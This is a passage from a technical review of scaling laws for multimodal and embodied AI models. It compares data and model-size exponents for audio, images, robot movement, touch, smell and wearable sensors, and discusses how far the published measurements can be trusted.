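| Shukor and colleagues | dense | 0.48 | 0.48 | – |
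| *Beyond Language Modeling* | dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | – |
| *Beyond Language Modeling* | mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | – |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | mixture of experts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Manakul and colleagues | dense | – | – | 0.58 |
| Wu and colleagues | mixture of experts | 0.35 | 0.31–0.38 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, with an encoder | mixture of experts | 0.58 | 0.54 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, without one | mixture of experts | 0.57 | 0.43 | – |

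The differences between these exponents matter more as compute grows. If compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.58 means using 55 times as much audio, while an exponent of 0.38 means using only 14 times as much. According to *Beyond Language Modeling*, the ratio of image data to text data that a dense model needs grows as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. That ratio would grow 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold between 1 billion and 1 trillion. With Khandelwal and colleagues' exponents, it would stay the same.

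### Why the measurements disagree

Manakul and colleagues think their data exponent is high because each audio token carries much less information than a text token, so a model needs more of them. Khandelwal and colleagues used 40 tokens per second instead of 100 and found a lower exponent, which fits this explanation.

However, *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) found that the best split of compute between model size and data shifted towards larger models as image resolution rose. Its models predict images one pixel at a time, and the best split was the one that gave the highest classification accuracy. The data exponent was 0.54 for images of 16 × 16 pixels, 0.47 for 32 × 32 and 0.34 at a still higher resolution. Neighbouring pixels in a sharper image are more alike, so each one should carry less new information. If that favoured more data, the exponent should have risen,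 so the information in each token can't be the whole explanation. No single exponent applies to images if it changes this much with resolution.

The model-size exponent also seems to depend on how much of the visual processing the main network has to do. Chen and colleagues tested this by training the same 11 sizes of language model with and without a pretrained image encoder. Removing the encoder raised the exponent on multimodal data from 0.464 to 0.570, and the 80% uncertainty ranges didn't come close to overlapping. The exponent on text hardly changed. Without an encoder, the language model has to learn to process images as well as words, so it makes sense that it needs more parameters. This may partly explain why *Beyond Language Modeling*, which used a frozen encoder, found that images call for more data rather than larger models.

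The type of model also changes the result, but probably in the opposite direction to the one Khandelwal and colleagues suggest. Their audio exponent favours larger models more than SODA's does, and they give two possible reasons. They used a mixture of experts, and their data was cleaner, with more information per token. But in the two studies that compared both types of model, the mixture of experts needed relatively more data. Shukor and colleagues' data exponent rose from 0.47 to 0.66, and the language exponent in *Beyond Language Modeling* rose from 0.53 to 0.59. A mixture of experts should therefore have made the audio result favour data more than SODA's does.

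Cleaner data is the more plausible reason. Manakul and colleagues point out that the developers of DeepSeek's text models found data exponents between 0.42 and 0.55, depending on the quality of the text. That range covers much of the disagreement among the table's text exponents, but not Wu and colleagues' 0.35.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise and the method of estimation, not from the models. In the SODA example, the loss changes by only 0.023, or 0.7%, between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Developers therefore lose little by choosing a slightly wrong size, but the exact minimum is hard to find. Khandelwal and colleagues repeated some runs with different random seeds and saw the loss vary by up to 0.3%, which is enough to move the minimum of such a flat curve. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues used two methods to estimate the text exponent for model size from the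 same training runs. They got 0.649 by fitting parabolas and 0.578 by taking the best model at each point along the training curves.

Researchers also differ in how they count parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues include the tables that convert tokens into vectors, which make up 45% of their smallest model and 13% of their largest. Their largest model is 18 times the size of their smallest if these tables are counted and 28 times if they aren't, so an exponent fitted to one count won't match one fitted to the other.

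The range of model sizes can matter even more. Khandelwal and colleagues refitted their law using only some of their six sizes. With the three smallest, the audio exponents imply that data should grow as C^0.63, which is close to SODA's result. Adding the fourth size reverses the advice by lowering the exponent to 0.38, where it stays as the larger models are added. SODA's result doesn't come only from small models, though, since its test models had between 77 million and 4.2 billion parameters.

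The 0.63 for images and the 0.58 for sound are therefore best treated as specific to the training recipes that produced them. A developer using a different tokenizer or encoder would have to measure the split again.

### When a steeper curve catches up

Despite these problems, developers use fitted exponents to predict which of two designs will be better at a scale they haven't tried. Chen and colleagues compared multimodal models with and without an image encoder. At the largest compute budget in their fit, the model without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same multimodal loss. But its loss was falling faster as compute grew, and the two curves should cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% range of 4 × 10²¹ to 10²². Recent flagship models use around 10²⁵. If developers train on five times as many tokens as would minimize loss for their compute budget,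 so that the model is smaller and cheaper to run, the crossing moves to about 1.2 × 10²².

The forecast assumes that both power laws continue, both designs have the same error floor and the encoder stays the same size. It also averages over very different material. Models without an encoder had almost caught up on science and mathematics questions, where the pictures are mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams. The extrapolated crossing comes much later for captions of natural photographs.

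The smooth curves leave out an early stage of training, when the multimodal loss of models without an encoder fell slowly and then dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues suggest this happens because the loss covers only text tokens. Image tokens receive a training signal only when text tokens use them, and at first the image tokens contain nothing useful. In one middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention going to image tokens rose from 0.22 before the drop to 0.65 after it. All the models at the best split had already passed the drop, so the power law describes only the loss after it.

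### Starting from scratch or from a text model

A developer who already has a text model can also skip the early part of the curve by continuing training from that model. Manakul and colleagues tested whether this helps with sound. They trained models with 600 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, 95% of them from speech recordings and their transcripts. They trained each size once from random parameters and once from Qwen3, a text model by Alibaba. The table shows the results for the larger size.

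| Test | From scratch | From a text model |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, words wrong | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Generated speech, words wrong | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Telling real written words from invented ones | 74.7% | 79.2% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation of a text | 44.5% | 47.1% |

Training from scratch was much better for speech recognition than starting from a text model. Early in training, the model trained from scratch got 19.7% of words wrong and the other got 29.2%, and the gap never closed. In written language, the model trained from scratch was still behind after 500 billion tokens, most of them audio. Manakul and colleagues recommend starting from scratch for general work with sound, but say a text model may be the better start where knowledge and reasoning matter more.

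Their translation experiment also suggests that text training helps little with sound. They trained 600-million-parameter models to translate speech into spoken English while keeping the speaker's voice. On a standard 100-point scale of translation quality, a model that started from Qwen3 scored 3.0 for Spanish and 4.5 for French, while one that started from random parameters scored 3.5 and 4.5. A model that started from SODA scored 13.5 and 14.7.

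The speech recognition result may partly reflect a training problem. The runs that started from Qwen3 were unstable, and in one of them a spike in the loss raised the recognition error from 21% to 34%. Making these models larger also raised their error, from 14.6% to 17.3%, while the error of models trained from scratch fell from 10.2% to 7.0%. Manakul and colleagues were able to do only one run of each kind and say that different settings might have stabilized the training.

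Starting from a text model gives a head start on images, but the advantage fades with further training. Shukor and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with models that started from a 1-billion-parameter text model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. On image captions, the models trained from scratch caught up in fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens. On plain text and on documents with pictures, catching up might take up to a trillion. Shukor and colleagues conclude that training from scratch could cost less overall, because training the text model also costs money. A developer who can download a text model for free still spends less by starting from it.

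## What happens when several kinds of data share one model

Starting from a trained text model saves money only if the new training doesn't harm its language ability. Khandelwal and colleagues took a model with 8.3 billion parameters that had trained on 100 billion text tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more that included images and sound. The final text loss was 2.59 when 40 billion of the new tokens were text and 2.78 when only 10 billion were, a 29% increase in reducible loss.

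In both runs the text loss jumped when the new data arrived, and in the run with little text it never settled again. Khandelwal and colleagues think longer training would have brought that run's loss back towards the 2.60 that their scaling law predicts. If so, most of the damage was temporary. The researchers fitted the law to 268 runs in which each model trained on one fixed mixture from the start, so it describes the lasting damage.

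### Competition, transfer and repetition

For each modality the law keeps the Chinchilla form, but it replaces model size and data with effective values:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N · exp(c · (1 − h))

D_eff = U · φ(r) · exp(Σ vₖ · hₖ)

Here h is the modality's own share of the training tokens, and hₖ is the share of each other modality k. U is the number of different tokens available, and r is the number of passes the model makes over them.

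The coefficient c describes competition for capacity. It was negative for all three modalities, at −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for sound. When text makes up a tenth of the training tokens, the model therefore behaves on text as if it had 66% of its parameters. At the same share, the figure is 47% for images and 19% for sound.

The coefficients v describe transfer, meaning how much one kind of data helps or hinders learning from another.

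| Source of the effect | On text | On images | On sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Sound | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |

Sound's effects on the other two are too unstable to distinguish from zero. Images do the most harm, especially to sound.

Suppose a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens. Images then make up one eleventh of the mixture, and multiplying that share by −0.558 gives −0.0507. Khandelwal and colleagues read this as a loss of 5.07%, so the images cancel the effect of about 51 billion text tokens, or roughly one text token for every two image tokens. (The exponential in the formula gives slightly less, 49.5 billion.)

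The resulting rise in loss is small. The data exponent for text is 0.34, so 5% less effective text raises the data penalty by 1.7%. Competition for capacity also reduces the effective parameters by 4%, which raises the size penalty by 1.4%.

The estimate of 51 billion tokens is also quite uncertain. When Khandelwal and colleagues left the largest of their six model sizes out of the fit, the coefficient fell from −0.56 to −0.28, which would halve the estimate to about 25 billion. When they fitted only the two smallest sizes, it was −0.04. Removing all the transfer terms left the law's average error unchanged, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. Removing the capacity terms raised the average error by 38%, so the evidence for competition is much stronger than the evidence for transfer.

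The negative effect of text on images combines two opposite results. Half of the image data put the picture before its caption, which trains the model to describe, and half put the caption first, which trains it to draw. When the two tasks were fitted separately, the coefficient was +0.40 for describing and −0.72 for drawing. In a mixture with 90% text, each image token would count as 1.43 tokens towards describing pictures and 0.53 towards drawing them. Some of the benefit to describing may have little to do with vision, because the loss for that task covers only the words of the caption.

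### What a second pass is worth

Images and sound are often scarcer than text, so developers may have to train on them more than once. The law values r passes over the same data at

φ(r) = 1 + R · (1 − e^(−(r−1)/R))

fresh passes, where R is the most that all the repeats together can add. The fit gave R = 1.00 for images and 1.76 for sound, so endless repetition of an image collection is worth one extra collection of the same size.

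| Pass | Worth for images | Worth for sound |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Third | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Fourth | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Fifth | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Earlier experiments found that text models could train on the same data about four times with very little harm. Khandelwal and colleagues caution that the difference may come from their use of mixtures of experts, which overfit repeated text sooner than dense models do. Model size also matters. Their smallest models learned almost as much from 5 billion image tokens seen twice as from 10 billion different ones, presumably because they lacked the capacity to learn more.

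Their general advice is to stop after two passes, but their worked example uses more. In it, a 120-billion-parameter model will train on 15 trillion tokens, with a trillion unique image tokens and 500 billion unique sound tokens available. Under the law, the average reducible loss over the three modalities is lowest with 2.6 passes over the images, 5.3 over the sound, and 9.7 trillion text tokens. A fifth pass over the sound adds little, but so does more text once there are nearly ten trillion tokens of it, since text counts for only a third of the average. Repeating the sound also raises its share of the mixture, which gives it back some capacity.

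### The pictures or the captions?

*Beyond Language Modeling* attributes most of the harm to text performance to the words that accompany pictures. Its researchers trained models on 520 billion text tokens plus 520 billion tokens of other data, and compared them with a model trained on the text alone. They measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

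Training on video without accompanying text made the model slightly better at predicting web text than the text-only model. Training on captioned images made it worse than any other mixture did. The researchers suspected that captions shift the model towards an unusual kind of writing, so they measured the distance between three sets of captions and ordinary web text. Captions rewritten by a computer were the furthest away, at 0.286 compared with 0.196 for the original web captions, and they also worsened text prediction more. Three sets are a small sample, and training on the captions without the pictures would be a more direct test. Even the model trained with video did slightly worse than the text-only model on a separate collection of notes, whose style differed more from the training text.

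*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (August 2026) found that pictures by themselves can slightly worsen a model's text prediction. The experiments combined 50 billion text tokens with 50 billion image tokens, mostly without captions, and varied how complicated the images were. Compared with training on text alone, plain coloured backgrounds lowered text perplexity by 0.21 and random noise lowered it by 0.18, while video raised it by 0.05 and ordinary photographs by 0.08. The paper's explanation is that different kinds of data both help each other and compete for parameters, and that the competition outweighs the help once the pictures are complicated enough.

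The two studies therefore disagree about whether video helps or hurts language, but the effects are tiny. The August study trained other models of the same size for longer, and their perplexities were between 15 and 19, so a change of 0.05 is about 0.3%. That study used a single random seed for every experiment, so an effect of that size could easily be noise.

### Which abilities help each other

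The August study also measured how much each kind of data helped with the others. Its researchers held one kind at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of another. Adding text steadily improved the models' ability to understand and draw pictures. Training them to describe pictures made them better at drawing but slightly worse at language. Training them to draw made little difference to their language or their understanding of pictures.

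To find out what carries over, they used computer-generated scenes of simple objects, from which they could remove a single concept. During training, for example, one model answered questions about yellow objects but never had to draw any. When later asked to draw them, it could not. Colours and shapes also failed to transfer from drawing to describing. Spatial relations, size and number partly carried over from describing to drawing.

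Knowledge that failed to transfer could still help models learn later, though this benefit would not have shown up in a test given immediately after the initial training. When the researchers put the missing colour or shape back into the training data, models that had already drawn it learned to recognize it faster than models that had never encountered it. Their accuracy during this retraining was 13 to 27 points higher on average.

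The finding that text improves drawing contradicts Khandelwal and colleagues' figure of −0.72. *Beyond Language Modeling* supports the August study: adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved the generated images at every budget up to 100 billion tokens. The results may differ because the modalities shared more of the network in some models than in others.

### Separate layers and separate experts

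The main parts of each layer in these networks are attention, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token by itself. In the August study, a model in which text and images shared both parts had a perplexity 0.27 higher than a text-only model. When each modality had its own feed-forward part, the perplexity was 0.21 lower than the text-only model's. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also separated the attention and the final normalization, because the model had become two networks side by side. They ran this comparison on plain backgrounds and strings of repeated letters, so the size of the effect may not hold for real data.

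The direction of the effect probably holds for real text and pictures. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, giving each its own feed-forward part lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. The extra parameters added no computation, since each token still used only one of the two parts.

A mixture of experts goes further by learning which feed-forward networks to use for each token. This lowered the perplexity from 15.06 to 12.49 and raised a score for following detailed drawing instructions from 0.57 to 0.63. The paper concludes that conflict between modalities is largely solvable, but these gains may not come only from reducing conflict. The mixture of experts had 13.5 billion parameters in total and the model it replaced had 2.3 billion, so it would probably have predicted text better even if both had been trained only on text.

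Comparing models of the same design trained with and without images is more informative. At 10²¹ training operations, a mixture of experts had a perplexity of 12.3 when trained on both text and images and 12.0 when trained on text alone, so by this measure the two kinds of data conflicted very little. The dense models showed no conflict, with a perplexity of 13.3 for the combined model and 13.6 for the text-only one. The case for a mixture of experts therefore rests more on its better overall results than on reducing conflict between modalities.

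Experts also don't always specialize by kind of data. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, each token used 16 of 256 small experts. Most of the experts specialized in text, while those for images, or for both, appeared mainly in the later layers. In Khandelwal and colleagues' models, each token used 2 of 16 larger experts, and text, images and sound used them in almost identical proportions. In practice, the three kinds of data therefore shared the feed-forward parts, much as in the design that did worst in the August study. This could explain why text interfered with drawing in their models but helped elsewhere. Their use of discrete image tokens is a less likely cause, because the August study found that text helped with such tokens too.

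### Adding images early or late

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, examined when a developer should introduce images. They trained language models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, each attached to an existing image encoder, and switched from text to captioned images at different times. Their law splits the loss into a part that depends on everything the model has learned so far and a part that depends on the current mixture:

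L = L₀ + A · D_base^(−α) ± shift

For the loss on captions, D_base is the number of caption tokens plus 0.013 times the number of text tokens, so it takes about 77 text tokens to lower this loss as much as one caption token does. Caption tokens help much more with text, where each one lowers the loss as much as 0.44 of a text token does. Documents with pictures among the paragraphs are closer to ordinary text, and a token from one lowers the loss on text as much as 0.77 of a text token does.

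The shift describes how training on a mixture pulls the model towards the kind of data that dominates the mixture. A larger share of captions lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss. For fixed amounts of text and captions, D_base is the same in any order, so only the shift depends on timing. Late fusion concentrates the captions in the final phase, which favours vision, while early fusion spreads them over the whole run, which protects language.

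Liew and colleagues tested this by training models of roughly 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 56 billion tokens, about 45% of which were captions.

| Schedule | Caption loss, 300M | Text loss, 300M | Caption loss, 1B | Text loss, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed from the start | 1.149 | 3.410 | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| Mostly text first, then 78% captions | 1.049 | 3.534 | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| All the text first, then only captions | 0.990 | 6.314 | 0.871 | 5.854 |

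The last schedule gave the best caption loss but ruined the models' language, so no developer would choose it. The middle schedule achieved more than half of that improvement and raised the text loss by only about 0.13.

Late fusion's advantage for captions shrinks as models grow. Across all their model sizes, Liew and colleagues found that the shift in caption loss falls as N^−0.5, while the shift in text loss stays the same. At that rate, a model a hundred times larger would keep a tenth of the caption advantage and all of the text disadvantage. The table suggests a slower decline. The advantage fell from 0.159 to 0.095 as the model grew about fourfold, whereas an exponent of −0.5 would have cut it to 0.078. The measured values imply an exponent of about −0.36, which would leave almost a fifth of the advantage in a model a hundred times larger.

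The advantage may also make little practical difference. Lower caption loss did not consistently improve scores on three question-answering tests about images and documents. On one of them, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% when trained on both kinds of data from the start and 68.4% when the captions came last. These tests require language as well as vision, and a model can lower its caption loss partly by learning the style of captions.

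The August study favours early fusion more strongly. In its main experiment, the later a model started training on visual data, the lower its visual scores were. But each model trained on a trillion tokens in total, so the last to start received only 100 billion visual tokens, compared with 500 billion for the first. A larger comparison was meant to give the early and late models the same amount of visual data. Early fusion led by 41.4% to 40.7% on visual questions and by 52.9% to 51.8% on language. The amounts can't have been exactly equal, because matching them required a trillion visual tokens, and the late model received images only in the last 800 billion tokens of its two-trillion-token run.

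A third experiment in the study avoids this problem. The researchers took models trained on zero to 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. The more text a model had learned from beforehand, the less it attended to image tokens and the weaker the signals in its image-processing layers. They call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a strong language model can often guess from the text what it should get from the image. The pattern fits the high scores that models get on visual tests without the images, though weak signals do not prove poor vision.

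### The curve of a sense added later

Each new sense has its own learning curve, and a model's position on that curve depends mostly on how much of that kind of data it has processed. When Liew and colleagues plotted caption loss against the amount of caption training, models with very different amounts of earlier text training fell on almost the same line. The text model's reasoning and knowledge can still raise its scores on questions about images, as the experiments with text-only training showed, but they hardly reduce the caption training needed to reach a given caption loss.

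The small head start from text does change the beginning of the curve. If the exchange rate of 0.013 held for a model trained on a trillion text tokens, the model would start with the equivalent of 13 billion caption tokens. With the caption exponent of 0.894, 60% of the original data penalty would remain after 10 billion real caption tokens, 14% after 100 billion, and 2% after a trillion. With caption tokens on a logarithmic axis, this curve is S-shaped, even though the underlying law is a power law. The estimate extrapolates well beyond Liew and colleagues' experiments, which used tens of billions of text tokens, and their law does not cover the first 4 to 6 billion caption tokens, where the loss behaves less regularly.

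A developer who wants to preserve the model's language ability must keep text in the mixture, which slows the model's learning of the new sense. If captions make up a tenth of the further training, the model needs about nine times as many tokens to reach the same point on the curve as it would on captions alone. This shifts the curve to the right by almost a factor of ten without making it any flatter. Competition for capacity has a similar effect, because a fixed mixture reduces the effective number of parameters by the same fraction at every model size.

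Repeating data does change the shape of the learning curve. In Khandelwal and colleagues' law, ten times as many fresh image tokens would cut the data penalty by 69%, but repeating the same images can cut it by at most 30%, regardless of the number of passes. For sound, the limit is 41%. Once the fresh examples run out, the curve flattens within a few passes, and only a larger model can lower the loss much further.

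## Touch, smell and movement, where data are scarce

Developers of image and speech models could start from photographs and recordings that people had already put online, but nobody had been recording the joint angles of a hand folding a shirt or the gases rising from a cup of coffee. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) notes that Epoch AI estimates there are roughly 300 trillion tokens of good text, while robotics has no comparable public stock of data. If returns to data are logarithmic, one advantage of having little data is that the next tenfold increase is still within reach, since a developer with 1,000 hours of recordings needs only 9,000 more.

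### How a model learns to move

A robot records the angle of each of its arm joints many times a second, along with pictures from cameras on its head and wrists. To make a vision-language model control a robot, developers usually add an *action expert*, a network that produces movements. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, which was built this way for the company Robbyant from an Alibaba model that already handled pictures and text.

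The vision-language model processes three camera pictures and a written instruction. The action expert receives the current joint positions and produces the next 50 movements as one block. For a robot with two seven-jointed arms and two grippers, each movement is a list of 16 numbers, so a block contains 800 numbers. In every layer, information can pass from the picture and word tokens to the movement tokens, but not back.

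The action expert produces each block by a form of diffusion, as some image generators do. It learns from blocks of movements that a human operator carried out, with random noise added. In use, it turns pure noise into a new block in small steps. The robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

LingBot-VLA learned from about 20,000 hours of teleoperation, in which people steer a robot through a task. Teleoperation is expensive because every hour requires a robot and an operator. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot touches, and that only part of what they record is useful.

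Several groups have therefore turned to video from head-mounted cameras that people wear while they work. Software estimates the positions of 21 points on each hand and converts them into joint angles for a robot hand. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), these movement labels helped more than the video itself. A robot without any such training succeeded in 40 of 80 attempts at four tasks. Adding the video alone gave 42 successes, adding arm movements gave 45, and adding finger movements gave 52.

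### Error against hours of data

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, an NVIDIA project with two universities, trained models on five amounts of human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. They measured the squared error of the predicted wrist and hand movements on 2,000 recordings held back from training. The lowest error at each size followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D

with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. D has to be in thousands of hours. The paper defines it in single hours, but that would make the error at 20,000 hours negative. Each tenfold increase in video thus lowers the error by 0.007.

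This is literally a logarithmic law, though five points over a twentyfold range are weak evidence against a power law. A power law with the same errors at both ends would differ from the line by only about 0.0005 in the middle. The trend also has to flatten by roughly three million hours, where the line reaches zero, because a squared error can't be negative.

Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, found the same form in work by the company GensPI and Tsinghua University. They used video from pairs of cameras, which gives an impression of depth, and varied the amount from 2,000 to 20,000 hours:

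L ≈ 0.101 − 0.005 · ln D

with D in hours. Ten times the video lowered the error by 18%, compared with 29% for the first tenfold increase in EgoScale. The two errors use different scales and test recordings, so the difference in steepness may not mean much.

The largest collection belongs to the company Generalist. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and a power law for the error after further training on a particular task:

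L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences, D_c is a constant and α is the exponent. The formula puts no floor on the error, so the predicted error approaches zero as D grows. Generalist uses the formula to forecast performance on handling clothes after a billion sequences. As with language models, the missing floor makes such long forecasts doubtful.

Model size affected the curve too. Generalist's models with a billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. The company says this is because small models can't absorb so much physical data.

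Some robot curves have an exponent that changes with compute. *RoboJEPA* (2026) measured how well models predict the effects of a robot's movements, and plotted the error against training compute. It fitted four formulas to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then used them to predict the results of models with 4 and 8 billion. The predictions from a power law with a gradually changing exponent had a half to a third of the error of those from an ordinary power law.

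### Does a lower error make a better robot?

In EgoScale, models trained on more video also performed better on a real robot. The models then learned five robot tasks, such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. The average share of each task completed rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. That is 32 percentage points per tenfold increase in video, although the score gives credit for partial success. Zheng and colleagues conclude that prediction error is a reliable guide to performance on a robot.

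But all of their models had the same design and differed in how much data they had learned from, so more data could improve both measures without either predicting the other well. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested this with four kinds of control model on a low-cost robot arm, using 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) had studied the same four kinds of model.

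Across 930 trials, versions of a given model with lower error tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations between error and success from −0.23 to −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect relation. However, the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well, and among versions trained on the same data, error did not predict success. Across the four kinds of model, the ranking was reversed, and the one with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

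Part of the problem was that the arm sometimes never started moving. When the researchers counted only the trials in which it moved, the correlation between prediction error and success was −0.81 for one model, SmolVLA. A curve for prediction error can therefore help a developer decide whether to collect more data for a particular design, but not predict which design will work.

Success rates on real robots also rose with data in other studies, though none gives a precise curve. The *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* experiment tested five amounts of labelled human video, from zero to 7,831 hours, and performance improved with each increase. The total rise was from 40 to 52 successes in 80 attempts, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. Wu and colleagues found a steady rise on 25 tasks as teleoperation data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

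How capable today's robots seem depends heavily on the choice of tasks. LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.9% of its attempts on 100 tasks across four types of robot, even after 130 demonstrations of each task. It succeeded in 88.6% of its attempts on 50 other tasks in a simulator, with more demonstrations of each. General-purpose models can't yet replace specialized ones. On 50 simulated tasks for robot hands, GPT-6 scored 5.2% by issuing movement commands, while the specialized GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 scored 30.6%.

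Companies report much higher success rates on selected tasks. In April 2026, Generalist reported that its next model, GEN-1, succeeded 99% of the time at packing phones, folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. GEN-0 averaged 64% on these tasks, and a version with no earlier training averaged 19%. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task.

The training data had less than doubled, from 270,000 to half a million hours, so it is unlikely to account for the whole gain. Generalist also used more compute, let the robots learn from their own attempts and changed how the model runs, so we can't calculate the slope of a data curve from these figures.

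Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) instead measures how much data a model needs for a new task. Given a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no further training, the model averaged 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar. After brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it averaged 83%.

### Touch

Touch sensors on robot hands commonly measure pressure at many points, or film a soft pad from the inside as it deforms. An encoder can turn either signal into vectors, much as it does with an image. Bi and colleagues added a small network that uses touch to correct the robot's planned movements and predicts what the hand will feel next.

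With touch, their robot pulled a paper cup from a stack or tore a sheet of paper in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 24 of 40 (60%) without it. The difference could easily be luck. In a larger simulated test that *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* cites, adding touch to NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 raised its success rate from 27.2% to 29.7%. GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 reached 51.4% on the same test without touch. Touch seems to help, but so far it has helped less than better training on pictures and movements.

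Touch datasets are small. GigaWorld-Policy-0.6's training data included almost 8,000 hours of human video, but only about 50 hours from each of two touch projects, T-Rex and DECO-50. People can't extract touch from existing video, and recording it is difficult. Bi and colleagues explain that a sensor glove stretches and rubs against itself as the hand closes, which produces signals even when the hand touches nothing. Robot hands also differ in shape from human ones, so one glove can't fit both, and data from a person's glove don't transfer directly to a robot's. A thousand hours of data from one hand may therefore be far less useful for another, whereas almost any image encoder can use the same photograph.

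### Smell

An electronic nose contains several gas sensors, each of which responds to a broad group of chemicals. A smell appears as a pattern of readings that changes as the gas reaches the sensors. *SmellNet* (2025) used cheap portable sensors to record 828,000 data points from 50 substances and 43 mixtures, and paired them with detailed chemical analyses. Its model, ScentFormer, uses the changes between successive readings and splits the recording into overlapping windows, much as speech software does with sound.

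A microphone that takes 16,000 measurements a second would match SmellNet's 828,000 in about 52 seconds. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because gas levels change far more slowly than air pressure, but SmellNet's 50 substances are also very few compared with the 18,291 categories in Google's 2017 image collection. SmellNet's tasks are correspondingly narrow, because its models only identify a known substance or estimate what is in a mixture. *New York Smells* (2025), a second large dataset, combines smell with other kinds of data.

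Researchers can use these datasets to compare methods, but not to establish how recognition improves with more data. That would require results from datasets of very different sizes, ideally recorded with the same sensors. The best-supported explanation so far for slow progress in smell is that the field has few recordings.

### Wearable sensors

Smartwatches and fitness trackers show how models can improve once a new kind of sensor becomes common. These devices record signals such as pulse and movement, which a model can divide into short stretches, just as it divides an image into patches. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) found that models got better at filling in missing readings and at other tasks as data, compute and model size increased. *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition* (2025) fitted scaling laws for models that identify what the wearer is doing.

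Later work extended the range. In *SensorLM* (2025), activity recognition kept improving with more data, but for some models the gains shrank beyond 12 million hours. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) covers two million to two billion hours of data and models with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The gains were largest when data and model size grew together, as one would expect from the Chinchilla formula.

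Two billion hours contain 120 billion minutes, so a wearable model can now have as many readings of each signal as a medium-sized language model has tokens. With data on this scale, an unfamiliar modality behaves much like text or images. However, *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) notes that most demonstrations used similar devices worn in the same place. Differences between devices might get worse with scale instead of averaging out.

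### Too little data, or a flatter curve?

Robots might be improving slowly because they are at the start of an ordinary curve, or because their curve is flatter. EgoScale supports the first explanation, since performance rose quickly with data and had not levelled off at 20,000 hours. But there is direct evidence of a flatter curve for precise work.

In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to insert a square peg into a hole and varied the clearance between them. At each clearance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent shrank as the fit became tighter. The table's last two columns follow from the exponents.

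| Clearance | Exponent | Failures removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 81% | 2.6 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 74% | 3.3 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 68% | 4.1 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 55% | 7.2 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 35% | 38 times |

The pattern was the same for stacking blocks and for rolling a ball into a target. To describe it, Xu and colleagues propose that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate depends on the clearance P as

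log N = m / (P − c) + n

where m and n are constants and c is the tightest clearance the system can handle. As P approaches c, the required data grow without limit. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm. It was lower with a camera on the robot's wrist than without one, so a better sensor can make possible what more demonstrations could not.

The second formula is less certain than the first because some of its values of N are extrapolated from the power laws. Each point also comes from a single training run, and the robot learned each task without the large-scale training on other data that current systems use. Such training can reduce the need for demonstrations. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), replacing a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with a 552-billion-parameter one raised success on a set of simulated tasks from 39.4% to 77.4%, with five demonstrations per task in both cases. The two models came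 from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the improvement.

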